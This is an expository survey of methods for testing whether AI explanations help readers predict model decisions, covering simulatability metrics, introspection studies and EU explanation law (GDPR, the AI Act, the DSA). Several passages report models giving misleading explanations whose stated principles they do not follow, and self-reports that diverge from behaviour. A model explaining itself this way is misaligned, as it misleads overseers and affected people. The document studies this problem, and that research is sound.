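Experiments with people are often too small to detect useful effects, because people are slow and need to be paid. A language model can answer thousands of prediction questions in an hour, so researchers now often use one as the reader, especially when the system giving the explanations is also a language model.

Suppose Ana's bank replaces its rule with a language model that reads each application and writes a decision with a reason. A test of its reasons has four steps:

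1. The bank's model decides Ana's case and explains the decision.
2. The researcher prepares an altered application, such as one in which Ana has a guarantor.
3. A second model, the reader, sees Ana's application, the decision and the altered application, and predicts the new decision. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The bank's model decides the altered application, and the researcher checks both predictions.

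Over many cases, the difference between the reader's two accuracies is the simulatability gain.

Like a person, a reader model might predict the right answer instead of the other model's answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) addresses this problem in its instructions by reminding the reader model that the other model is sometimes wrong and that it answered the two questions in separate calls.

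### Explanations that give the answer away

In an earlier, easier version of the method, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had the reader predict the model's answer to the same question the explanation was about. An explanation can then succeed just by repeating the answer. They estimated that explanations written by people revealed the answer about 85% of the time in one collection and 97% in another, so discarding all such explanations would have left very little to study.

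Hase and colleagues sorted the explanations into two groups instead. They counted an explanation as leaking if the reader could name the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. They then worked out the gain in each group and gave the groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (gain from leaking explanations + gain from the others)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the reader's accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the other 20 confuse the reader and lower its accuracy from 70% to 60%. The plain gain is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22 points, but the LAS score is ½ × (30 − 10) = 10 points. A model can't raise its LAS score merely by leaking more often. But the adjustment is only partial, because the 30 points in the leaking group may still come from the leak.

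The reader was T5, a small language model by today's standards, which Hase and colleagues trained on the answers it had to predict. People's explanations of their own answers scored 14.7 on common-sense questions and 4.3 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The best of the four kinds of explaining model scored 10.3 and 6.7, about the same as people given the margins of error. The worst scored −7.1 and −15.8, mainly because its non-leaking explanations misled the reader.

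Online workers also rated the explanations, and their ratings did not follow the LAS scores. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

### Generality and precision

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) dealt with leaks by testing explanations on new questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model then says that penguins can't, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though that answer is correct.

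For each explanation, language models write several new questions, and readers pick out those that the explanation lets them answer. Precision is the share of these questions on which the reader correctly predicts the model's answer. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions, so an explanation that applies to very different questions has high generality.

This generality is not a good measure of general information, as the original loan model shows. Here, the similarity of two applicants is the share of the three facts they have in common. From the whole rule, Ana can predict the decisions for all seven other applicants. Pairs of these applicants have an average similarity of 0.43, so the rule's generality is 0.57. From the stated reason and the guarantor sentence together, she can predict only two other decisions, for someone like her but with high debt and for someone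 like her but with a guarantor. These two applicants share one of the three facts, so the generality is 0.67. The two sentences score higher than the whole rule because generality measures how varied the questions are, not how many of them the explanation answers.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were leading models at the time. On yes/no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, their explanations had a precision of about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. On choosing the better of two replies to a post, precision was about 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02).

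These figures have no baseline. A reader who knew only the model's first answer might also have predicted 80% of its other answers. Chen and colleagues did show that the content of the explanation matters. When the models had to justify the answer they had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers also tested explanations on altered questions.

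### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, combined altered questions with a baseline. Their score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the gain divided by the largest gain that was possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the reader's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30%. An NSG of 100% means that the reader got every prediction right with the explanations, and a negative NSG means that the explanations lowered its accuracy. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives an NSG of 30%, so the score is hard to interpret without the baseline accuracy.

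NSG is a net figure. If explanations raise a reader's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the reader makes 210 mistakes in 1,000 predictions instead of 300. NSG is the same whether the explanations corrected 90 mistakes and caused none, or corrected 150 and caused 60. The difference matters to an overseer who worries about misleading explanations.

Mayne and colleagues used seven public datasets on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and employee turnover. They turned each record into a short description and asked models a yes/no question about it, such as whether the patient has heart disease. The altered question was about another real record that differed in one or two features. Using real records avoids impossible cases, such as the medically inconsistent patients that an earlier method produced by having a language model write the changes. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions.

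They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results of five readers. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but helpfulness had no clear relationship with size among the commercial models.

The NSG varied widely by subject. Averaged over all the models, it was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one group of people or another. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations had no measurable effect on predictions or made them worse. A developer therefore can't take a high average NSG as evidence that a model explains itself well on a new subject.

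### Misleading explanations and random answers

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers make the wrong prediction after reading it. Across the ten models with a listed rate, the rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. A reader who believed this explanation would have predicted that the car would also stay on course if the men and women were swapped. When the researchers swapped them, the model chose to swerve, so the men died again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

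In the income questions, changes in education made highly misleading explanations about 1.4 or 1.6 times as common (the paper gives both figures), but changes in sex, race or age made them no more common. These results don't support the view that models mislead mostly about sensitive subjects. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models have difficulty describing how they use the features most relevant to the task, which fits the results better than an attempt to hide bias.

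Some wrong predictions result from random variation in the model's answers rather than from a flaw in the explanation. If a model approves the same application in four runs out of five, a reader can predict a single run correctly at most 80% of the time. Mayne and colleagues measured this variation for two models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. A reader who always knew the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, roughly two fifths of what was possible. Random variation therefore explains part of the shortfall for these two models, but most of it has another cause.

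### How much comes from knowing oneself

An explanation could help a reader without containing information available only to the explained model. If another bank's model also refused Ana and wrote that low income is a risk, its explanation might be just as useful to a reader. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The reader models also came from other families.

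| Explained models | NSG with their own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations scored higher than those from other models in every family, and the confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That is reasonable, but the advantage is small. The other models' explanations scored 88% to 95% as high, so another capable model working from the question and the answer could have supplied most of the information the readers gained.

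*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found something similar with three small open models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The reader, GPT-5 mini, predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The paper also compared what models write about themselves with feature attributions, which a separate tool finds by changing parts of the passage and seeing how the answer changes. The table gives the range across the three models of the gain in exactly correct predictions, measured on 1,204 pairs of questions.

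| Explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence with its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's justification after it answered | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The tool's evidence, rewritten more fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

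A quoted sentence helped the reader much more than the model's own justification, and making the tool's evidence more fluent removed most of its value. Fluency is therefore a poor predictor of how much an explanation will help.

Step-by-step reasoning did best, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that produced it. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the reader predicted Llama 3's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. This helps the reader predict any careful model's answer to a question about an Office of Eastern Medicine.

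Step-by-step reasoning does not always have this advantage. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between reasoning before the answer and a justification after it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that justifications helped machine readers very slightly more than step-by-step reasoning did. The advantage may exist only in tasks where the reasoning mentions facts from a shared text.

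*Would this change your answer?* (2026) provides the most important evidence against a general benefit. It tested explanations of how models had behaved in transcripts by having five readers of very different ability predict the effect of changes to the transcripts. Two Qwen models' explanations gave the readers no benefit beyond the transcript. The paper suggests that its results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. This is plausible, because a patient's record has only a few features that could matter, while a transcript has many. Two models from one family are not enough to settle the question, but the NSG figures can't be assumed to hold for ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

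### Are these tests of faithfulness?

Mayne and colleagues present NSG as a measure of faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper from July 2026, argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit language models' explanations of themselves, and cites their study among the attempts to measure it. It gives three main reasons:

- Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.
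- A tiny change in the wording, such as a missing comma, can alter the answer.
- Researchers often delete or replace words, and a model may treat the resulting unnatural text in unusual ways or ignore it and rely on what it already knows.

NSG can address much of this. Researchers can measure random variation by repeating the questions, as Mayne and colleagues did for two models. Their altered questions describe real records, so nobody has to delete words. They also reached the same conclusions with different versions of the prompt. If a model still changes its answer because of a comma, a low score is correct in one sense, since the explanation left out the fact that commas matter.

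Another objection in the opinion paper is that asking for an explanation can change the decision it is supposed to explain. Mayne and colleagues varied whether the model answered or explained first. This keeps the result from depending on one order, but asking for an explanation can still change the decision.

These replies support NSG more as a measure of information than as a measure of faithfulness. Explanations by other models scored nearly as well as the model's own, although those other models had no access to what determined the answer. A high NSG therefore shows that an explanation helps a reader predict the model, but not that the model used the stated reason.

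*From Plausible to Actionable* excludes simulatability in a footnote, on the grounds that it is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. But simulatability is the measure closest to the paper's own aim of judging explanations by whether people can act on them. Ana, for example, can act on the guarantor sentence only if it correctly predicts what the model will do when she finds a guarantor.

### What the reader learns beyond nearby cases

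These tests mostly measure counterfactual information about cases close to the one explained. Suppose the bank's new model uses ten yes/no facts. Of the 1,023 possible applicants besides Ana, only 55 differ from her in one or two facts. An explanation could let the reader predict all 55 decisions but give no information about the other 968. Averaging over thousands of applicants doesn't change this, because each explanation is still scored only on cases close to the one it explains.

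The tests can also miss information about why a program made a decision. The two programs that refuse Carla for different reasons make the same decision about every altered application, so an explanation that gave the wrong program's reason could score as well as one that gave the right one.

For general information, a researcher has to know the model's whole rule, and nobody has such a rule for a language model. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got around this by training a rule into the model. They invented 100 characters who each made one type of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between two apartments. Every option had five attributes, and every character had five random weights between −100 and 100. The character preferred the option with the higher total:

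total = weight₁ × value₁ + … + weight₅ × value₅

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing the models the weights each character gave to the attributes. They then used the models' new choices to estimate the weights they were applying, and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models could not answer from common sense, because the weights were random, or by looking back at their choices, because each question had its own conversation.

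The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the actual ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, without the training, the correlations were close to zero (0.10 and −0.01). The trained models' reports accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the actual weights (the square of the correlation). They contained some information about the rule, but someone who relied on them to predict a close choice would often be wrong.

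Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights of half the characters, and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

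A correct report doesn't prove that the model examined its own decision process. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models did, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) likewise notes that training may have stored a description of the preferences, which the model later retrieves. An overseer should care about the difference, even if someone who only wants to know the preference weights may not, because a stored description could become outdated if further training changed the model's choices.

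In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, whose internal workings they could inspect. Partway through the training of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, its choices already followed the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with the weights it was using (0.25). After three times as much training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports correlated negatively with their actual weights, so believing the reports would have been worse than ignoring them. Atkinson and colleagues could not explain the negative correlation.

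Good behaviour is therefore no evidence of accurate reports. Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the network for a sign of accuracy instead. They measured how much each part of a small trained addition contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34 for 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 for 32 with inaccurate ones. The two groups overlapped, so a developer can't yet use the method to decide whether to believe a particular model. Its advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know the right answer in advance.

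Reports about broader tendencies seem less reliable. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' answers to personality questionnaires with the advice they gave in matching scenarios. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most chose the impulsive course in more than half of the scenarios. The self-ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. This may be partly because broad statements leave out exceptions. For example, a model may report that it prioritizes other people's views but sensibly advise against doing so when a view is harmful.

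Training may help here too. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small trained addition that makes a model report behaviours it has learned. This addition works on a much wider range of behaviours than an earlier method. The paper also notes that models without such training describe their learned behaviours unreliably.

Most of this research compares reports with behaviour directly, so it measures whether a report is true but not whether a reader can use it to predict the model. A researcher could combine the two methods by giving a reader the five reported weights and asking which apartment the model will choose. The reader might need to be a machine, since people did badly at predicting a model's apartment prices when they could see its eight weights.

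### Whether a machine can stand in for a human reader

A language model's gain from an explanation is the information that particular model can use, and a person may get more or less from the same text. For example, a language model can easily multiply five weights, but a bank's customer may not want to try.

Hase and colleagues compared their T5 reader with people by taking the test themselves on 600 items. For each item, they recorded whether the explanation corrected the prediction, made it wrong or made no difference. Their results matched T5's on 351 items, and the rank correlation was 0.29. The explanation corrected T5's prediction on 159 items, but it corrected the researchers' prediction on only 50 of those, often because they could already predict the answer from the question.

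In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed more closely with people. On the yes/no questions, agreement corrected for chance was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, compared with 0.50 between two people. On the choice between two replies, it was 0.30, compared with 0.27. But the annotators had passed an exam on the task and had instructions to judge what an explanation logically implies, so the figures measure something narrower than agreement on what ordinary readers would learn.

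Hong and Roth's comparison addresses the question most directly because it measured how much explanations helped both people and machines. They told 28 volunteers about a "robot", which was really GPT-4, and showed them its answer to a yes/no question. The volunteers predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. Seven methods produced the related questions, for example by replacing a word with a near-synonym or changing "all" to "some".

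| Reader | Average gain with explanations |
|---|---|
| Weaker language model | About 31 points |
| Stronger language model | About 15 points |
| People | 2 points |

People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct answers out of 700, a difference that chance could easily produce. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve predictions by both machines and people, but their data are too weak to support this conclusion for people.

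The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The machine readers' averages cover explanations from three models, while the volunteers saw only GPT-4's. The machines could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often once they had an explanation. Still, on the items that people answered, the machine reader's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, and random guesses would have matched half the time. A researcher who had tested only machines would have greatly overestimated how much these explanations help people.

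The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, far more than their accuracy did. This may be partly because some inferred more than the explanations supported. In a written comment, one participant who had read that being a mail carrier is less dangerous than some other jobs concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous. A test with machine readers would not reveal such overconfidence in people.

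Machine readers may also start with an advantage in predicting a model's answers. Hase and colleagues found that people were better at predicting people's answers and models were better at predicting models' answers, with an average difference of almost 13 points. A reader that can already predict how language models tend to answer has less to learn from an explanation than Ana does. In that respect, a machine test could underestimate how much an explanation would help her, so researchers can't correct for the difference by lowering every machine result.

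Language models are still useful as readers for comparing many explanations before a smaller test with people. For this purpose, the order of the results matters more than their size, and the order can be fairly stable when the model changes. When *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* repeated part of its comparison with DeepSeek-R1 as the reader, step-by-step reasoning again came first and quoted sentences did best among the attributions. But the rankings from two models may agree and still differ from people's, and no study has yet compared the gains of people and models on enough explanations to show whether their rankings are similar.

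When an explanation's reader will be a machine, such as a monitor that checks another model's reasoning for signs of trouble, a machine test is the right one, provided it uses that same monitor. *Would this change your answer?* also tested models that researchers had trained to explain themselves. Their explanations helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the model's behaviour.

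## What the law asks deployed systems to explain, and how explanation texts are scored

Most explanations reach people without first being tested on readers. But several laws regulate what a bank in the European Union has to tell an applicant in a refusal letter. Lawyers have argued over much the same distinctions as those between general, particular and counterfactual information, although the laws don't use these terms.

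### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, such as the automatic refusal of a loan application. Under Article 15, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the same information even if the person doesn't ask for it.

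The "logic" could mean the bank's whole rule or its reason for refusing Ana. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, distinguished explanations of how a system functions from explanations of a specific decision. This is close to the distinction between general and particular information. A company can describe a system's general criteria before the system decides anything, but it can give the reasons for a specific decision only afterwards. They argued that the GDPR required only explanations of how a system functions, because its one mention of a right to an explanation of a decision is in recital 71, part of the non-binding introductory text.

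On that reading, Ana could find out that the bank considers income, debt and guarantors without learning why it refused her. She would learn more from the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and Mittelstadt later proposed with Russell. A bank can give these without publishing its model, even if the law doesn't require them.

### The refusal of a ten-euro phone contract

The EU's highest court addressed the question in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

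An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information, but the company added nothing. The Vienna court that had to enforce the ruling appointed an expert, who listed the minimum she should get:

- the personal data that went into her score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data would have received the same value

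The list covers all three kinds of information. The formula is general, CK's data and values are particular, and the intervals are counterfactual, since she could use them to see how much a fact about her would have to change before it made a difference. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) takes a different approach. It gives CK "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism functioned and the result it produced, so the GDPR covers more than Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had thought. The judges then dealt with the form of the explanation:

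- **Formulas.** Sending someone a complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- **The real procedure.** The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The complexity of the system is no excuse.
- **Changed data.** The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

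How much information is usable depends on the reader. An ideal reader could work out everything from the formula, but CK probably could not. Ana's bank could still send her its whole rule, which is one sentence long.

The second point makes faithfulness a legal duty. A letter that gave Ana's credit history as the reason, when the model never receives it, would break the law however reasonable it sounded. Dun & Bradstreet likewise has to explain how the actual assessment produced a different result from the one it reported to CK.

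The third point allows counterfactual information but does not require it, and it may conflict with the second. The bank would still have refused Carla, who has low income, high debt and no guarantor, if her income had been higher. If the bank told her this, she might conclude that it had ignored her income, although the program that checks income first had used it. A bank that relies on counterfactuals should therefore also list the data its program used.

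According to the Court of Justice, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must still give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person gets. A judge might therefore see the formula while CK sees only a summary. This division is sensible because the judge can check whether the summary is true.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

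The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, the European Commission's current text). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a leasing industry notice, confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

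The main elements of a decision are particular information, whereas the system's role concerns what the bank did with the model's output. If a clerk refused Ana after seeing the model's recommendation, Ana could ask whether the clerk was free to ignore it. Article 86 also adds most here. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* points out that the GDPR's right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 has no such limit, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

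Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force a few days earlier. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Omnibus kept this general date but postponed the requirements for systems like the bank's from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

In practice, Ana may have to wait, because the amending law on EUR-Lex also postpones the section that defines which systems are high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that definition. Another provision exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start, unless the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this exemption could let a bank keep an old model and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Until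 a court or the Commission clarifies this, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

### Rules for online platforms

Two other EU laws apply to platforms. One of them, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires a platform that removes a post or restricts an account to send the user a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the contents of this statement include the facts the platform relied on, whether it used automated means, which rule the content broke and why, and how to seek redress. The DSA also requires a general description of how moderation tools work. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) explains that this description helps people avoid posting forbidden content, while the reasons for a particular removal help them challenge it.

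The Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation of 2019 protects companies that depend on platforms, such as hotels on a booking site. It requires platforms and search engines to disclose the main parameters that determine their rankings.

| Law | Who gets the explanation | What it must cover | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | People affected by a fully automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | General and particular, though counterfactual may be enough |
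| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Particular |
| DSA, Article 17 | Users whose content or account a platform restricts | The facts, the rule and any use of automation | Particular |
| P2B Regulation, Article 5 | Businesses that a platform ranks | The main parameters, why they matter, and the effect of paying | General, and counterfactual about payment |

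Of these provisions, only the one about paying for a better rank requires counterfactual information. Ana has no clear right to the sentence about the guarantor, although it would probably help her most.

### Scoring a text without readers

A regulator can't run an experiment for every letter, so an automatic score would be useful. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) proposes one, the Degree of Explainability (DoX), which Matarese and colleagues recommend for systems that users can't question. DoX is based on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's view that explaining something means answering questions about it to make someone understand. A text scores well if it contains a lot of material relevant to basic questions such as why and how, which Sovrano and Vitali call archetypes.

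The calculation has six steps:

1. List the aspects that the text should explain. For Ana's letter, these could be "income" and "guarantor".
2. Combine every aspect with every archetype to get questions such as "Why income?"
3. Split the text into details, which are short clauses, and find the ones about each aspect.
4. Have a language model convert each question and each detail into a list of numbers. The similarity between the two lists is the detail's pertinence to the question.
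5. Drop details that repeat a more pertinent one, and ignore any pertinence below a threshold of 0.15.
6. Add up the remaining pertinence for each question and average the totals over all the questions.

As a formula:

P(q, a) = Σ p(d, q, a)

Average DoX = Σ P(q, a) ÷ (|Q| × |A|)

Here p(d, q, a) is the pertinence of detail d to the question that combines archetype q with aspect a. The first sum covers the details left after step 5, and the second covers all the questions. |Q| and |A| are the numbers of archetypes and aspects.

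This example uses Ana's stated reason, "refused because income is low and there is no guarantor", and only two archetypes, "why" and "in what case". The pertinence values are invented.

| Question | Pertinence of the matching detail | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Why income? | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Why guarantor? | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| In what case income? | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| In what case guarantor? | 0.10 | 0 (below the threshold) |

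The average DoX is 1.30 ÷ 4 = 0.325. The score has no maximum, because every new detail can add to it.

### What the experiments found

Sovrano and Vitali tested DoX on two systems. One used a neural network to decide on loans and listed the factors that would have to change for a different result. The other predicted the risk of heart disease and explained its predictions with a version of SHAP.

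The first experiment compared the scores of each system's page with and without the XAI output. The second compared the full page with versions that also drew on other web pages, 58 about credit or 103 about heart disease. Both experiments used two language models, MiniLM and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), to calculate every score.

| Experiment and system | Less information (MiniLM / USE) | More information (MiniLM / USE) |
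|---|---|---|
| First, loans | 0.46 / 0.23 | 1.52 / 0.86 |
| First, heart disease | 0.53 / 0.27 | 1.49 / 0.84 |
| Second, loans | 1.19 / 0.72 | 18.75 / 12.86 |
| Second, heart disease | 0.21 / 0.16 | 21.59 / 17.55 |

DoX rose whenever there was more text to read. The full heart disease page was used in both experiments, but its MiniLM score fell from 1.49 in the first to 0.21 in the second because Sovrano and Vitali changed the list of aspects. A DoX score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which aspects were on the list, just as an IP score is hard to interpret without knowing the test questions.

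The second experiment also used quiz results from earlier studies with people. In the loan study, 51 people had only the page and 52 could also open explanations drawn from the web pages. Five of the seven questions could not be answered from the page alone, and the second group did better on those (p = 0.007). In the heart disease study, 89 students each used one of four versions. On the 15 of 18 questions that could not be answered from the plain page, students with each of the three richer versions did better than those with the plain page (p-values from 0.0002 to 0.02).

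These results are too weak to support Sovrano and Vitali's conclusion that DoX can serve as a cheaper substitute for user studies. Unsurprisingly, people who had access to the answers did better than people who did not. Each study also compared only two levels of DoX (the three richer heart disease versions shared the same material), so the results don't show whether a modest rise in the score would help readers.

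The 15 heart disease questions were also about medicine, such as the symptoms of high blood pressure. The other three were about the patient's predicted risk, such as which factors mattered most and what cholesterol level would raise it. These three questions are much closer to particular and counterfactual information, but the comparison excluded them because the plain page already answered them.

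### Which questions match the three kinds

"Why was Ana refused?" asks for particular information, "how does the model decide?" asks for general information, and "what if Ana had a guarantor?" asks for counterfactual information. Sovrano and Vitali mention "what if" as an example of an archetype, but neither of the two lists they took from linguistics for the calculation includes it. The closest entries are "in what case" and "unless what". "Who", "whose", "where" and "when" match none of the three kinds, yet they count as much as "why" in the average. Sovrano and Vitali recognise that some questions may matter more to people, but they think equal weights are probably the only objective choice.

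In the first experiment, the separate scores for each archetype hardly differed, so a regulator would probably learn little by looking at them instead of the average. With MiniLM, the loan page scored 1.53 for "why" and 1.46 for "where", although it is hard to see what information about "where" it could contain. With the other language model, "why" scored 0.64, less than "where" (0.73) and "when" (0.87). The scores seem to reflect whether a text is about the right subject much more than which kind of question it answers.

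### Why a false text can score well

DoX measures relevance, and a false statement can be as relevant as a true one. If "debt" is on the list of aspects, the sentence "refused because of your debt" is a relevant answer to "Why debt?", even though Ana's debt made no difference. "A guarantor would not have helped" would probably score about as well as the true guarantor sentence, because both are about the same thing. Sovrano and Vitali say that truth and explainability are different properties, and that they assume the information is correct.

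They also suggest using DoX to assess compliance with the law. But the GDPR requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and nobody can tell from the text alone whether an explanation provides one. The GDPR also requires the account to be concise, whereas DoX favours longer texts. The heart disease version that gave people more than 50 printed pages scored about 100 times as high as the plain page, although the Court of Justice wanted to spare CK that kind of explanation.

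A low score is more informative than a high one. If a letter scores zero for "guarantor", it contains nothing relevant about guarantors, and a regulator could use such scores to find gaps in thousands of letters. Someone would still have to check whether the letters with higher scores were true.

### Audits of real explanations

*An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (Sovrano, Lognoul and Bacchelli, 2023) examined how Amazon, Booking, Tripadvisor, Google, Bing and Yahoo explain their rankings. Three legal experts and more than 130 other people assessed the texts, which give general information. Both quality and quantity varied substantially. Google's explanation had 52 links and documents averaging 1,680 words, while Yahoo's had 3 links and an average of 174 words. The information was often scattered over several pages, and not all the booking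 and shopping platforms had put it in their terms and conditions, although the law requires them to.

The audit used a checklist with questions such as whether the text gives the main parameters and why they are the main ones. The questions that come closest to counterfactual information are whether businesses can pay for a better rank and what effect paying has. Official guidelines call for all the main parameters, but Sovrano and colleagues dropped the word "all" from their question because no platform said explicitly that its list was complete. A platform could therefore pass while leaving out an important parameter. Sovrano and colleagues also tested ChatGPT and a tool based on DoX as automatic assessors and found the results promising, though Sovrano co-invented DoX.

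In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022) had customers use their GDPR rights to ask 26 insurers in five countries how they set premiums. The replies had shortcomings and omissions. One possible reason is that the GDPR's language versions differ, which the paper shows could lead to different interpretations. For the word "meaningful", some versions stress that the information must be useful, and others that it must be important or easy to understand. The Court of Justice has since held that these meanings complement each other.

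The largest source of particular information is the public database to which platforms submit their DSA statements of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* reports that studies of the database have found large differences between platforms in what they submit. The statements follow a fixed format, so researchers can easily see which fields a platform filled in, but not whether the stated reason was the real one.

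Official audits under the DSA don't necessarily fill this gap. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the audit reports on platforms' recommendation systems and found that those for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the two platforms have different users. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only briefly, so an explanation that was accurate when audited may not be accurate a year later.

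CK's case was in effect an audit of a single credit explanation, more thorough than a checklist. "Equal weighting" is a clear answer to how the company calculated her score. The Vienna court had reason to doubt that answer only because it could compare the good score CK had received with the assessment that led to her being refused the contract.
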